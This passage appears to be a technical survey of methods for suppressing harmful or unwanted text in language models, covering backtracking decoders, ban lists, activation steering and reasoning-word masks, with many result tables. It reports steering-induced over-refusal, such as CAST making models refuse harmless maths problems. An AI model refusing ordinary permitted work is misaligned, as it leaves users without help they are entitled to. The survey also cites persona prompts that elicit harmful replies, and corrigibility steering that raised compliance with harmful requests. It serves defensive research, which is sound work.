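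Approximately Aligned Decoding also goes back, but only after the model has written something forbidden. It subtracts the probability of that text from the model's distribution. Then it goes through the text from the beginning, keeps each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, capped at 1, and replaces the first token it rejects. In the example, it starts with A slightly too often because some texts that start with A finish without an error, and the method then doesn't go back to replace A.

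Melcer and colleagues tested this on a hard constraint, writing without a given vowel. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 25 prompts with each method, and human raters scored the quality of the text from 1 to 5. They also rated how well the text respected the spirit of the rule from 1 to 3, unless it contained the vowel, in which case it got a 1.

| Method | Quality | Spirit of the rule | Model calls per token kept |
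|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Local masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

ASAp, an earlier method, starts over after each failure but never draws the same failed text twice. It often reached the limit of 2,000 model calls after producing only a word or two.

With "a" forbidden, local masking produced "brn" for "brain" and used Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The model was already committed to words that needed the letter, so it misspelled them. Going back to an earlier point in the text let it choose different words. This test involved no harmful text, but with a list of forbidden slurs, local masking could similarly produce a misspelled slur where going back could produce a sentence that doesn't call for one.

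Going back forces a product that shows replies word by word to delay some text, because it can't retract what the user has already read. The Antislop sampler and other methods that discard or revise text share this drawback. The delay can be short, since a limit of two to eight tokens preserved most of the improvement in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

The decoder can also estimate h before it commits to a token. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) do this by training a hidden Markov model, an older and much simpler language model with a fixed number of hidden states, to imitate the large model. Because a hidden Markov model has the same mathematical structure as an automaton, they can combine the two and calculate exactly how likely the simple model is to obey the rule from any point.

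These calculations guide the choice of tokens, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects for the differences between the two models. Without this correction, a modest error in h can have a large effect. If an estimate put h after A at 5% instead of 1%, a decoder using only the formula would start with A 31% of the time.

Dang and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. It blocks any token that would make it impossible to finish the text within the length limit. This helps with JSON, where a model under local masking can keep opening brackets until it reaches the limit. In one test, local masking with 16 parallel texts produced valid function calls 95.4% of the time, while this method always did. It doesn't help enforce a ban list, because an unfinished text can still obey a ban.

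The full method made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, while local masking made it 8% slower. With 16 texts generated in parallel, the full method's accuracy on function calls was about 71.5%, compared with 69.7% for local masking. With a single text, it scored 56.2% on database queries, compared with 59.8% for local masking. Training the hidden Markov model took two to five hours on one GPU. An operator can change the ban list without retraining this model, because only the automaton depends on the list.

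### Unlisted equivalents keep their share

Exact conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted texts. If the model was three times as likely to write a paraphrased insult as a polite reply, it still is after conditioning. The floor S ÷ (S + H) from the single-step calculation therefore also applies here, with S and H as the probabilities of whole texts.

This can leave more or less harm than local masking, depending on what the permitted texts say. The table shows two versions of the A and B example, with an insult as the banned phrase.

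| Permitted texts | Harm originally | After local masking | After exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of A insults in other words, B is polite | 90.0% | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| The rest of A is polite, B insults in other words | 99.1% | 10.0% | 91.7% |

In the first version, local masking doesn't reduce harm because it replaces one insult with another. Exact conditioning removes most of the harm by avoiding the opening that led to the insults. In the second version, local masking happens to force the model into a rare polite ending, while exact conditioning leads it to the other insult, which was already more likely than that ending. Preserving the model's relative probabilities is therefore a disadvantage when the next most likely output is also harmful.

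The first version seems more typical. An opening that nearly always leads to a slur probably has few friendly endings.

### A test on toxic word lists

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, provide the closest test on harmful text. Their method, GEN-C, works on whole sentences:

1. The model writes a sentence without interference.
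2. For each position, the software calculates how likely every token in the vocabulary would be there, given the rest of the sentence. It then treats the positions as independent.
3. With that simplification it can condition on the ban list exactly, and it draws a sentence that obeys the list.
4. It does this several times, weights the results to correct for the simplification, and picks one in proportion to the weights.

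In an illustration of GEN-C, the model first writes "He's full of" followed by a swear word, and GEN-C produces "He's full time employed" instead. A step-by-step ban would have kept "full of" and forced a different noun. GEN-C also checks the standard tokenisation of each result, so it catches a listed word even when the model generates it as an unusual sequence of tokens.

They ran Llama 3 8B on RealToxicityPrompts with a public list of profanity and slurs. The table shows how often at least one of several continuations per prompt was toxic according to Perspective API. The number of continuations is unclear because the paper gives it as 5 in one place and 25 in another.

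| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.3% | 7.6% | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step word ban | 32.4% | 6.9% | 14.50 |
| GEN-C | 28.0% | 6.4% | 14.50 |

With the same list, GEN-C reduced toxicity on toxic prompts by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the ordinary ban. This difference is consistent with the idea that sentences leading toward a listed word tend to be toxic even when the word itself is blocked. Neither method changed perplexity much, but the word block in Ko and colleagues' tests of SASA raised it sharply. Those tests used only the most difficult prompts, while most of the prompts here were harmless.

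GEN-C only approximates the true conditional distribution, so exact conditioning might do better or worse. But GEN-C does guarantee that no listed expression appears. The model still produced a continuation that Perspective rated toxic for 28% of the toxic prompts, so something that wasn't on the list must have caused those ratings.

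## Steering activations instead of tokens

Blocking a listed word leaves the relative probabilities of an unlisted synonym and harmless text unchanged. Activation steering can change them because it alters the activations from which the model computes its logits. It tends to make related words less likely as a group, including unlisted ones. But steering can't guarantee that a given string never appears, and it often changes behaviour the operator wanted to keep.

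### Building and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a list of numbers with one entry for each number in the model's activations at some layer. To build one, an operator collects some texts that show the unwanted quality and some that don't, and runs them all through the model. The vector v is the average activation on the unwanted texts minus the average on the others. While the model is writing, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

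h + αv

The strength α is positive to encourage the quality and negative to suppress it. Suppose activations had only two entries instead of thousands. If insulting texts averaged (3, 1) and polite texts averaged (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). Setting α = −0.5 would then lower the first entry by 1 at every step.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, trace the method to Turner and colleagues' *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which used a single pair of contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues extended it in 2024 to averages over many prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 generated texts that showed a concept such as "evil" and 500 that either showed its opposite or came from an empty prompt.

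### Conditional steering

Constant steering adds the vector at every step of every reply. If the vector promotes refusal, the model also starts to refuse harmless requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, tackle this with a second vector that acts as a switch. Their method, CAST, works like this:

1. Build a refusal vector by contrasting replies that begin with a refusal with replies that begin by complying.
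2. Build a condition vector by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones.
3. When a new prompt arrives, measure how closely its activations align with the condition vector at one layer.
4. If the result is on the harmful side of a threshold, add the refusal vector from then on. Otherwise leave the activations alone.

A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful. Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. It raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight model, from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones.

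CAST's switch can trigger on harmless prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that every model tested scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems when using CAST. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them.

### Capping an activation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations leave a chosen range. They had models answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as a ghost or a hermit. Subtracting the average activation in the roles from the average for the normal assistant gave a vector pointing towards the model's usual character. With v scaled to length 1, the software replaces h with

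h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v measures how far the activations extend along v, and τ is the lowest value allowed, so the method sets a floor despite its name. If τ is 5 and h·v is 3, the software adds 2v to raise h·v to 5. If h·v is 7, nothing changes. Replacing min with max sets a ceiling instead, which would suit a vector that points towards something harmful.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in 912,000 replies. That threshold is close to the assistant's average, so capping probably also changes the activations slightly in many ordinary replies. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, then gave the models 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful content. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests.

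Without capping, the models in the study answered 65% to 89% of such prompts harmfully, so a 60% cut would leave 26% to 35%. The settings were the best of many tried on these tests, so they might do slightly worse on new prompts. The vector measures distance from the usual assistant, not harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

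### From activations to logits

The effect on individual words is easiest to see when the software adds v after the last layer. The model then has only to multiply the activations by its output matrix W, which has one row for each token. Call the row for token i its output vector, wᵢ. Leaving aside a final normalisation step, the logit of token i is wᵢ·h, and steering changes it to

wᵢ·(h + αv) = wᵢ·h + α(wᵢ·v)

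Steering at this point shifts the logits by αWv, so it is a logit bias on every token, with the sizes determined by v. An operator can compute Wv in advance to see which tokens' logits will fall the most.

For tokens i and j with output vectors wᵢ and wⱼ, the shifts differ by α(wᵢ − wⱼ)·v. The size of this difference is at most |α| ‖v‖ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, so tokens with nearly identical output vectors get nearly identical shifts.

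In the earlier example, listed tokens had a probability of 0.50, unlisted equivalents 0.30 and harmless tokens 0.20. Suppose steering shifts their logits by −2.0, −1.8 and 0.

| | Before | Multiplied by | Result | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tokens | 0.50 | e^(−2.0) | 0.068 | 0.21 |
| Unlisted equivalents | 0.30 | e^(−1.8) | 0.050 | 0.16 |
| Harmless tokens | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

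Steering lowers the harmful share from 0.80 to 0.37, whereas a hard block on the listed tokens could lower it only to 0.60. Steering also stays closer to the original distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.44 nats compared with 0.69 for the block. Doubling α would lower the harmful share to 0.08, because steering also suppresses the unlisted equivalents that a block leaves available.

Steering can also suppress harmless words, by the same arithmetic. Suppose the operator wants to suppress "poison", which has the synonym "toxin", and the output vector for "antidote" is similar enough that its logit shifts by −1.5. A hospital's assistant is writing first-aid advice. At some step, "antidote" has a probability of 60%, "poison" and "toxin" have 1% each, and unaffected words have 38%. Steering cuts "antidote" to 26%, whereas a soft penalty of 2 on "poison" alone would have left it at about 61%.

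These shifts are invented, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw related words move together in real models. They steered strongly towards a concept and recorded the most likely next words. For "evil" these included "murderous" and "deadly", and for "medical" they included "clinical", "patients" and "diagnostic". Steering towards "lying" also made "truth" more likely, although it means nearly the opposite.

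### Why earlier layers break this account

Operators usually steer in the middle of the model, where the remaining layers still have to process the changed activations. The logits are then

W × normalise(h + αv + R)

where h is now the activation the last layer would have produced without steering, and R is everything the later layers do differently because their input has changed. The vector v itself survives to the end because each layer adds its output to its input. But R depends on the prefix, so multiplying v by W no longer predicts the shifts.

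In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, placing a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector worked much like a token bias and mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Just adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement.

Vectors at earlier layers worked differently from the last-layer vector. By the end of the model, the changes they caused had a cosine similarity of about 0.21 with that vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. A vector one layer before the end acted largely through the final layer's computation and favoured words such as "calculations".

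Reading a vector from an early layer through W can be misleading. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), a vector that was trained on mathematics problems aligned with programming terms at layer 2, words about checking results at layer 17, and linking words such as "therefore" at layer 30. An operator who read only the layer 2 words would have misjudged the vector's purpose.

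Steering at earlier layers has an advantage, because its effect can vary with context. A constant vector added after the last layer can't do this, and neither can a fixed logit bias.

The normalisation step matters most at high strengths. As α grows, αv dominates the other terms, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach values that don't depend on the prompt. At low strengths, in their simplified model, the average prediction error rises with the square of α, so halving the strength cuts the added error to about a quarter. They found the same U-shaped error curve around zero strength in real models.

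### Tests on harmful prompts and toxic text

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering works across different wordings. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Another model wrote 19 variants of each prompt with the same intent, including paraphrases, misspellings and translations into French and Spanish. For each original, it also wrote ten harmless prompts, five that reused the harmful words and five that kept the structure.

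All the methods in the test push the model towards refusal. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push to how harmful a prompt seems, and AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to have no effect on harmless prompts. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts not refused.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
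|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Constant steering | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

Steering carried over to wordings that an English word list would miss, but constant steering made Gemma refuse more than 70% of the harmless prompts. The conditional and adaptive methods usually did less damage, though Llama still refused at least a quarter of the harmless prompts under every one of them.

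Some of these refusals had little to do with vocabulary. AlphaSteer made Llama refuse many harmless prompts that resembled a harmful one only in structure, an error that blocking a list of words can't cause.

A general test can miss this kind of damage. With CAST, Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.5 percentage points, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 22 points. CAST's largest loss on MMLU was 3.4 points, so its collapse on mathematics in *AlphaSteer* is probably due to the threshold and the type of question.

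Other work from 2026 measured what the model writes, not just whether it refuses. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) steers only some entries of the activations. It skips entries that don't reliably distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. At each step, it also skips any entry whose current value already looks more typical of non-toxic text.

Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma-3 4B's continuations were toxic. CAST lowered this to 3.70%, and adding GAPS to CAST lowered it to 2.14%. DSAS adjusts the steering strength to the amount of toxicity it detects. Within the same limit on lost capability, it reached 3.52% alone and 0.48% with GAPS, the best result.

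Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove everyday subjects such as football and babies. A judge model scored the presence of the subject itself, so paraphrases still counted. In Gemma, CAST reduced this score to 65% of its original value, and CAST with GAPS reduced it to 49%.

Steering every token may also be unnecessary. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues argue in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) that many tokens already fit the intended behaviour, and that steering them only pushes the activations away from those the model saw in training. They compared ways of choosing which tokens to steer while keeping the share of steered tokens fixed. One of their methods picks the tokens whose activations fit the intended behaviour least. Another also tracks recent tokens, so that a reply that keeps departing from that behaviour gets more steering than one that departs briefly. These two methods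 changed behaviour the most and best preserved fluency.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as giving concise answers, admitting uncertainty and detecting harmful intent. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, depending on the model (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B).

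They tested each working vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four replies per strength. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours, and they used the slope of the score against the strength to measure the size and direction of each side effect. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths, while random vectors moved scores by about 0.007.

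The similarity between two steering vectors only weakly predicts these side effects. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. This is partly because similarity is symmetric and side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

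Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal, so an operator can't infer from a low similarity that a new vector will leave refusals intact. They added all their vectors near the middle of the model, so later layers could change the effect. Their alternative method estimates how a vector's effect travels through those layers, and it correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as major.

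### Steering compared with prompting

An operator could also tell the model what to do in a prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models using 15 measures. No steering method had a stronger effect than their main prompting method without also causing more side effects overall.

The table gives some of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model. A judge model scored each quality from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a learned method that varies its strength from token to token.

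| Method | Gain in intended concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The plain difference of averages did worse than prompting on all three measures. A-PSR had a stronger effect than prompting, but its replies strayed from the request more often. That may be acceptable to an operator who needs the stronger effect.

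Models in these tests had to express a concept rather than avoid one, so the ranking might change for harmful text. Still, prompting takes so little work that an operator should try it before building a steering vector.

### Replacing part of the model

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, try to reduce side effects by changing the part of the model that receives the vector. Their method, supervised transcoder replacement, replaces one layer's multilayer perceptron (the component that processes each token position separately) with a transcoder, which spreads the same computation over many more features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering a few specialised features is meant to disturb the model less than steering numbers shared by many concepts.

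They train the transcoder both with and without steering. With steering, it should strengthen the intended behaviour while keeping replies to harmful requests close to the original model's. Without steering, it should reproduce the original model. The operator then freezes the transcoder and builds a steering vector for it in the usual way.

The tests steered models towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification. This had a serious side effect: the models answered more harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the vector was a simple difference of averages. None of these 1,073 requests came from the training datasets.

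| Model | No steering | Steering the original model | Steering with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 32.8% | 12.3% |

The replacement removed most of the damage and kept most or all of the gain in corrigibility. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, the corrigibility score was 77.1% without steering, 80.3% with ordinary steering and 79.5% with the replacement. But Yu and colleagues had to train the replacement on examples of the behaviour they wanted to protect. Each vector had 22 to 33 side effects, so an operator may not know in advance which ones to include.

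### Combining steering with a block

The main argument for steering is that a single vector can reduce harm in paraphrases and translations that nobody thought to list. Capping or conditional steering can limit how often steering changes the activations. The drawback is that an operator has to check unrelated behaviour as well as the target behaviour.

Steering also gives no guarantee about exact strings, as the forbidden words that survived it in the Taboo experiment showed.

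An operator can use both methods, because steering acts on the activations and a block acts on the logits computed from them. In the example with shifts of −2.0 and −1.8, adding a hard block on the listed tokens lowers the harmful share from 0.37 to 0.20 and raises the KL divergence from 0.44 to 1.03 nats. The block removes the listed words, while steering weakens the synonyms that would otherwise gain the most probability from the block. Adding the block doesn't undo steering's effect on harmless words like "antidote", so the operator still has to test the steering vector on ordinary requests.

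## What suppression costs in quality

A ban list or a penalty can also damage text that has nothing harmful in it. When Ko and colleagues added a word filter to SASA, perplexity nearly tripled, but a perplexity score doesn't reveal what went wrong. There are at least four possible causes, and they call for different remedies:

- False matches: the decoder suppresses harmless text because it shares a token or a string with something on the list.
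- No good alternative: the listed word is the right one in this context, and every replacement is worse.
- Repeated intervention: many small changes add up over a long text.
- Unfamiliar text: the decoder pushes the model into a prefix it would hardly ever have written, and the model continues it badly.

Two papers compared how soft and hard suppression affect quality. In *Antislop*, Paech and colleagues removed stock phrases from fiction. In *CALM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) suppressed words such as "Wait" in the chain of thought of reasoning models. Neither paper tested harmful content, so the results show how suppression affects the rest of the text but not how much harm it would prevent.

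### How the Antislop sampler works

Models overuse certain words and phrases. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, for example, the name "Elara" appears about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. A ban on the first token of each phrase would also hit harmless words, so the Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. After each new token, it searches the text for listed words, phrases and regular expressions. It also stores the probabilities from earlier steps.
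2. When it finds a match, it goes back to the phrase's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It applies min-p truncation and draws again.
5. If it draws the same token again, it ignores the phrase at that position from then on. Otherwise it could loop forever.

Step 3 is equivalent to a soft logit penalty of λ = 23 × s. At s = 1, the token keeps a ten-billionth of its probability, which is effectively a hard block.

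With "catatonic" on the list, the sampler therefore penalises "cat" only where the model has just gone on to complete the longer word.

The sampler goes back only to the start of the listed phrase, so it keeps the words before it. If the model writes a listed swear word after "He's full of", the sampler can choose a different noun but can't replace "full" the way GEN-C did.

### The tapestry example

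The strength s matters most when a user asks for a listed word. Paech and colleagues work through a case where a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and min-p is 0.1.

The model writes "The art of Tapestry", which triggers the sampler. At that position, "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005. The penalty multiplies 0.99 by 10^(−2), which gives 0.0099. "Mural" is now about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", still below the 10% that min-p requires, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and the essay stays about tapestry.

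At s = 0.4, "Tapestry" would instead fall to about 0.0001, below "Mural", and would be chosen in at most 17% of draws. With min-p at 0.1 and s at 0.4, the sampler always removes a phrase if its first token was less than 1,000 times as likely as the best alternative, and always keeps it if the ratio was above 100,000. Few words in ordinary prose lead by that much, so nearly all listed phrases disappear, but the lead can be very large when the user has dictated the exact wording.

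In one test, Paech and colleagues asked for a 500-word story that used a listed phrase exactly three times. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from normal writing and still allowed those the user had asked for.

That works well for clichés, and it would also suit a company that wants less swearing but allows it in quotations. It would be a poor way to suppress instructions for making a poison, because a direct request could be enough to get past the ban.

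### What false matches cost

The main comparison used Gemma-3-12B, lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, and 1,000 writing prompts per condition. GPT-5 graded the stories for grammar, coherence, repetition and overall quality. Without suppression, the average score was 68 out of 100.

With the longest list, banning tokens with a bias of −100 lowered the score to 28. The stories became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Paech and colleagues considered token banning unusable even at 2,000 patterns. The sampler removed every listed pattern, and the score rose slightly.

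This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of false matches. Both methods act on the first token of a phrase, but the ban acts whenever that token is a candidate, while the sampler acts only when the rest of the phrase has followed. The sampler also removed everything on the list, so the damage came from blocking tokens in the wrong places, and the comparison is little evidence against hard blocking itself.

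Most slur lists have hundreds of entries rather than thousands, so banning their tokens should do less damage to text quality. The risk is greater for lists of names or chemicals, which share more fragments with ordinary words.

The sampler is accurate but slow, because every match discards text that the model has already written. With a long list, this can happen hundreds of times in one story. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so a text took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Their software also wasted some work because it fetched text from the model in chunks and checked each chunk only when it was complete.

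An operator who has the model's weights can avoid the delay by retraining. Each time the sampler went back, Paech and colleagues recorded the rejected token and the acceptable alternatives, then trained Gemma to prefer the alternatives. Retraining with the 8,000-pattern list made the model use those patterns 83% less often. The retrained model's writing score was 67.5, and its accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed. But retraining doesn't guarantee that a string will never appear.

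### Going back when the text is harmful

Paech and colleagues leave toxic text to future work, but others have applied backtracking to it. These methods backtrack based on a judgment about safety, whereas the Antislop sampler uses a list of strings.

*CARE* (2025) describes a decoder that holds the latest tokens in a buffer before the user sees them. A guard model, which is a separate safety classifier, checks the user's request and everything written so far. If it classifies the text as unsafe, the decoder discards the buffer and rewrites it using an intervention such as a different temperature. Because the guard model checks the whole text, it can in principle catch harmful paraphrases that are missing from a blocklist. But it can also raise a false alarm, which makes the decoder discard good text.

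How far back the model goes to make a correction also affects quality. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) criticises methods that restart the whole answer, because a single toxic sentence can occur after pages of acceptable text. Its method, BSAFE, trains the model to return to the offending passage and replace only that passage. This keeps more of the answer, but the opening it keeps may have led to the problem.

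### Suppressing "Wait" in reasoning models

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after they have found it, and many of these extra checks begin with "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm". CALM suppresses these three words, but only once the model seems to have settled on an answer. At the end of each reasoning step, the software makes the model state a provisional answer on a separate branch, then discards that branch. Suppression begins once four provisional answers in a row agree and the model has written at least ten steps.

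Liu and colleagues compared two versions. The hard one blocks any token that would complete a listed word. The soft one subtracts

λ = 10 × (1 − ρ^c)

where c is the number of listed words the model has written since suppression began, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.98, the first "Wait" is free. The penalty is 0.2 after one use, 1.8 after ten and 8.7 after a hundred, so an occasional second thought costs little while a long run of them becomes harder to continue.

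Covering three words required 60 strings, including different capitalisations, versions with a leading space, and every spelling of "Hmm" with one to twelve m's.

The table gives the average over four mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, with three runs of each. The models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Method | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens | 32B accuracy | 32B tokens |
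|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 64.59% | 8,254 | 73.16% | 6,968 |
| Soft penalty | 66.47% | 6,518 | 72.92% | 5,745 |
| Hard mask | 65.73% | 6,192 | 73.23% | 5,465 |

The hard mask saved more tokens on both models. The soft penalty was more accurate on the 7B model and the hard mask on the 32B model, but these differences are too small to show which method is more accurate. On the 32B model, the hard mask's lead of 0.31 points depends on one more correct answer in 90 attempts at one competition and one more in 120 at another. When Liu and colleagues varied the growth rate ρ on the 7B model, accuracy also rose from 61.9% at 0.95 to 67.1% at 0.98, then fell to 63.8% at 0.99. A real effect of the growth rate would probably be smoother.

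A judge model also rated reasoning from the soft and hard versions almost equally for completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification. The soft version averaged 85.9 out of 100 and the hard version 85.8, while unsuppressed reasoning scored 82.9.

### Which words can a model do without?

Which words were suppressed mattered more than whether the suppression was soft or hard. Liu and colleagues had started with eight candidates: the three above plus "So", "But", "Therefore", "However" and "Maybe". They tested different lists on the 7B model, using the hard mask and 500 mathematics problems.

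| Words suppressed | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.33% | 3,847 |
| "Wait", "Alternatively", "Hmm" | 92.27% | 2,843 |
| "But" only | 91.40% | 3,255 |
| "Therefore" only | 91.87% | 4,000 |
| All eight | 90.13% | 3,316 |

Suppressing all eight words lowered the score by 2.2 points, or about 11 problems out of 500. It also reduced token use by only about half as much as suppressing three. With "Therefore" suppressed, the model wrote more than before. A plausible reason is that proofs need connectives, so the model has to find a longer way to say the same thing. That would mean it had no good alternative to the suppressed word, although the test can't rule out the other causes.

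Other researchers disagree about whether such masks lower accuracy. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) looked for tokens at which the model's activations carry the most information about the correct answer. Many of these were words that prompt further thought. Setting their probability to zero significantly reduced accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks, while suppressing other tokens had little or no effect.

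Three more papers from the same month reached nearly the opposite conclusion:

- *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised such words and reports almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems, with about 1,000 fewer tokens per reply.
- *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocked them during generation and found shorter reasoning with no overall loss, including on questions about images and video.
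- *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocked "Wait" only when the model gave it a low probability, since those cases tend to introduce pointless confirmation of a correct step. Accuracy held up.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) included a control that helps resolve this in their later study, *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They masked about 30 words associated with reflection, then masked similar numbers of ordinary words instead. They chose one set of ordinary words at random, including "first", "total" and "value", and another to match how often the reflection words occur. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt.

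| Hard mask on | 1.5B, school maths | 1.5B, competition maths | 7B, school maths | 7B, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.6% | 15.1% | 91.2% | 21.6% |
| Reflection words | 75.6% | 10.1% | 89.5% | 23.4% |
| Random ordinary words | 74.6% | 7.3% | 88.8% | 20.1% |
| Equally frequent words | 74.4% | 10.0% | 88.4% | 20.5% |

Masking ordinary words was worse than masking reflection words in every column, which contradicts the 2025 finding that other tokens hardly matter. The smaller model lost accuracy on both tests whichever words were masked. The larger model was less affected, and masking reflection words raised its accuracy on a set of general reasoning tasks from 63.7% to 66.0%.

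Some of these gains may come from the length limit. Yu and colleagues stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens, but in Liu and colleagues' tests a 7B model needed about 15,000 on average for competition problems. A mask that shortens the reasoning lets more replies reach an answer before the limit. In the study that penalised thinking words, failures from excessive reflection or from running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. Liu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, so their results depend less on this effect. They also suppressed nothing until the answer was stable, which protects the earlier reasoning, where second thoughts are most useful.

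### When the right answer is on the list

A hard block is harmless in one well-defined case. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the answer itself stays available and the prompt and prior reasoning remain the same. With Z for the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step, the correct answer ends up with

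original probability ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least as large as the original probability. If a correct one-token answer has a probability of 40% and the mask removes wrong answers with a total probability of 20%, the correct answer's probability rises to 50%.

In one set of tests, models had to join the last letters of four names. A mask that allowed only four-letter answers raised a 1.7B model's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%. The written reasoning was the same with and without the mask.

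The proof doesn't cover CALM or the other masks on reasoning words, because those change the reasoning. It also fails if the mask removes the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested that case too. They asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words, so the models had to choose from ten substitutes, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical".

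| Model | Original labels | Substitutes only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6% | 85.8% |

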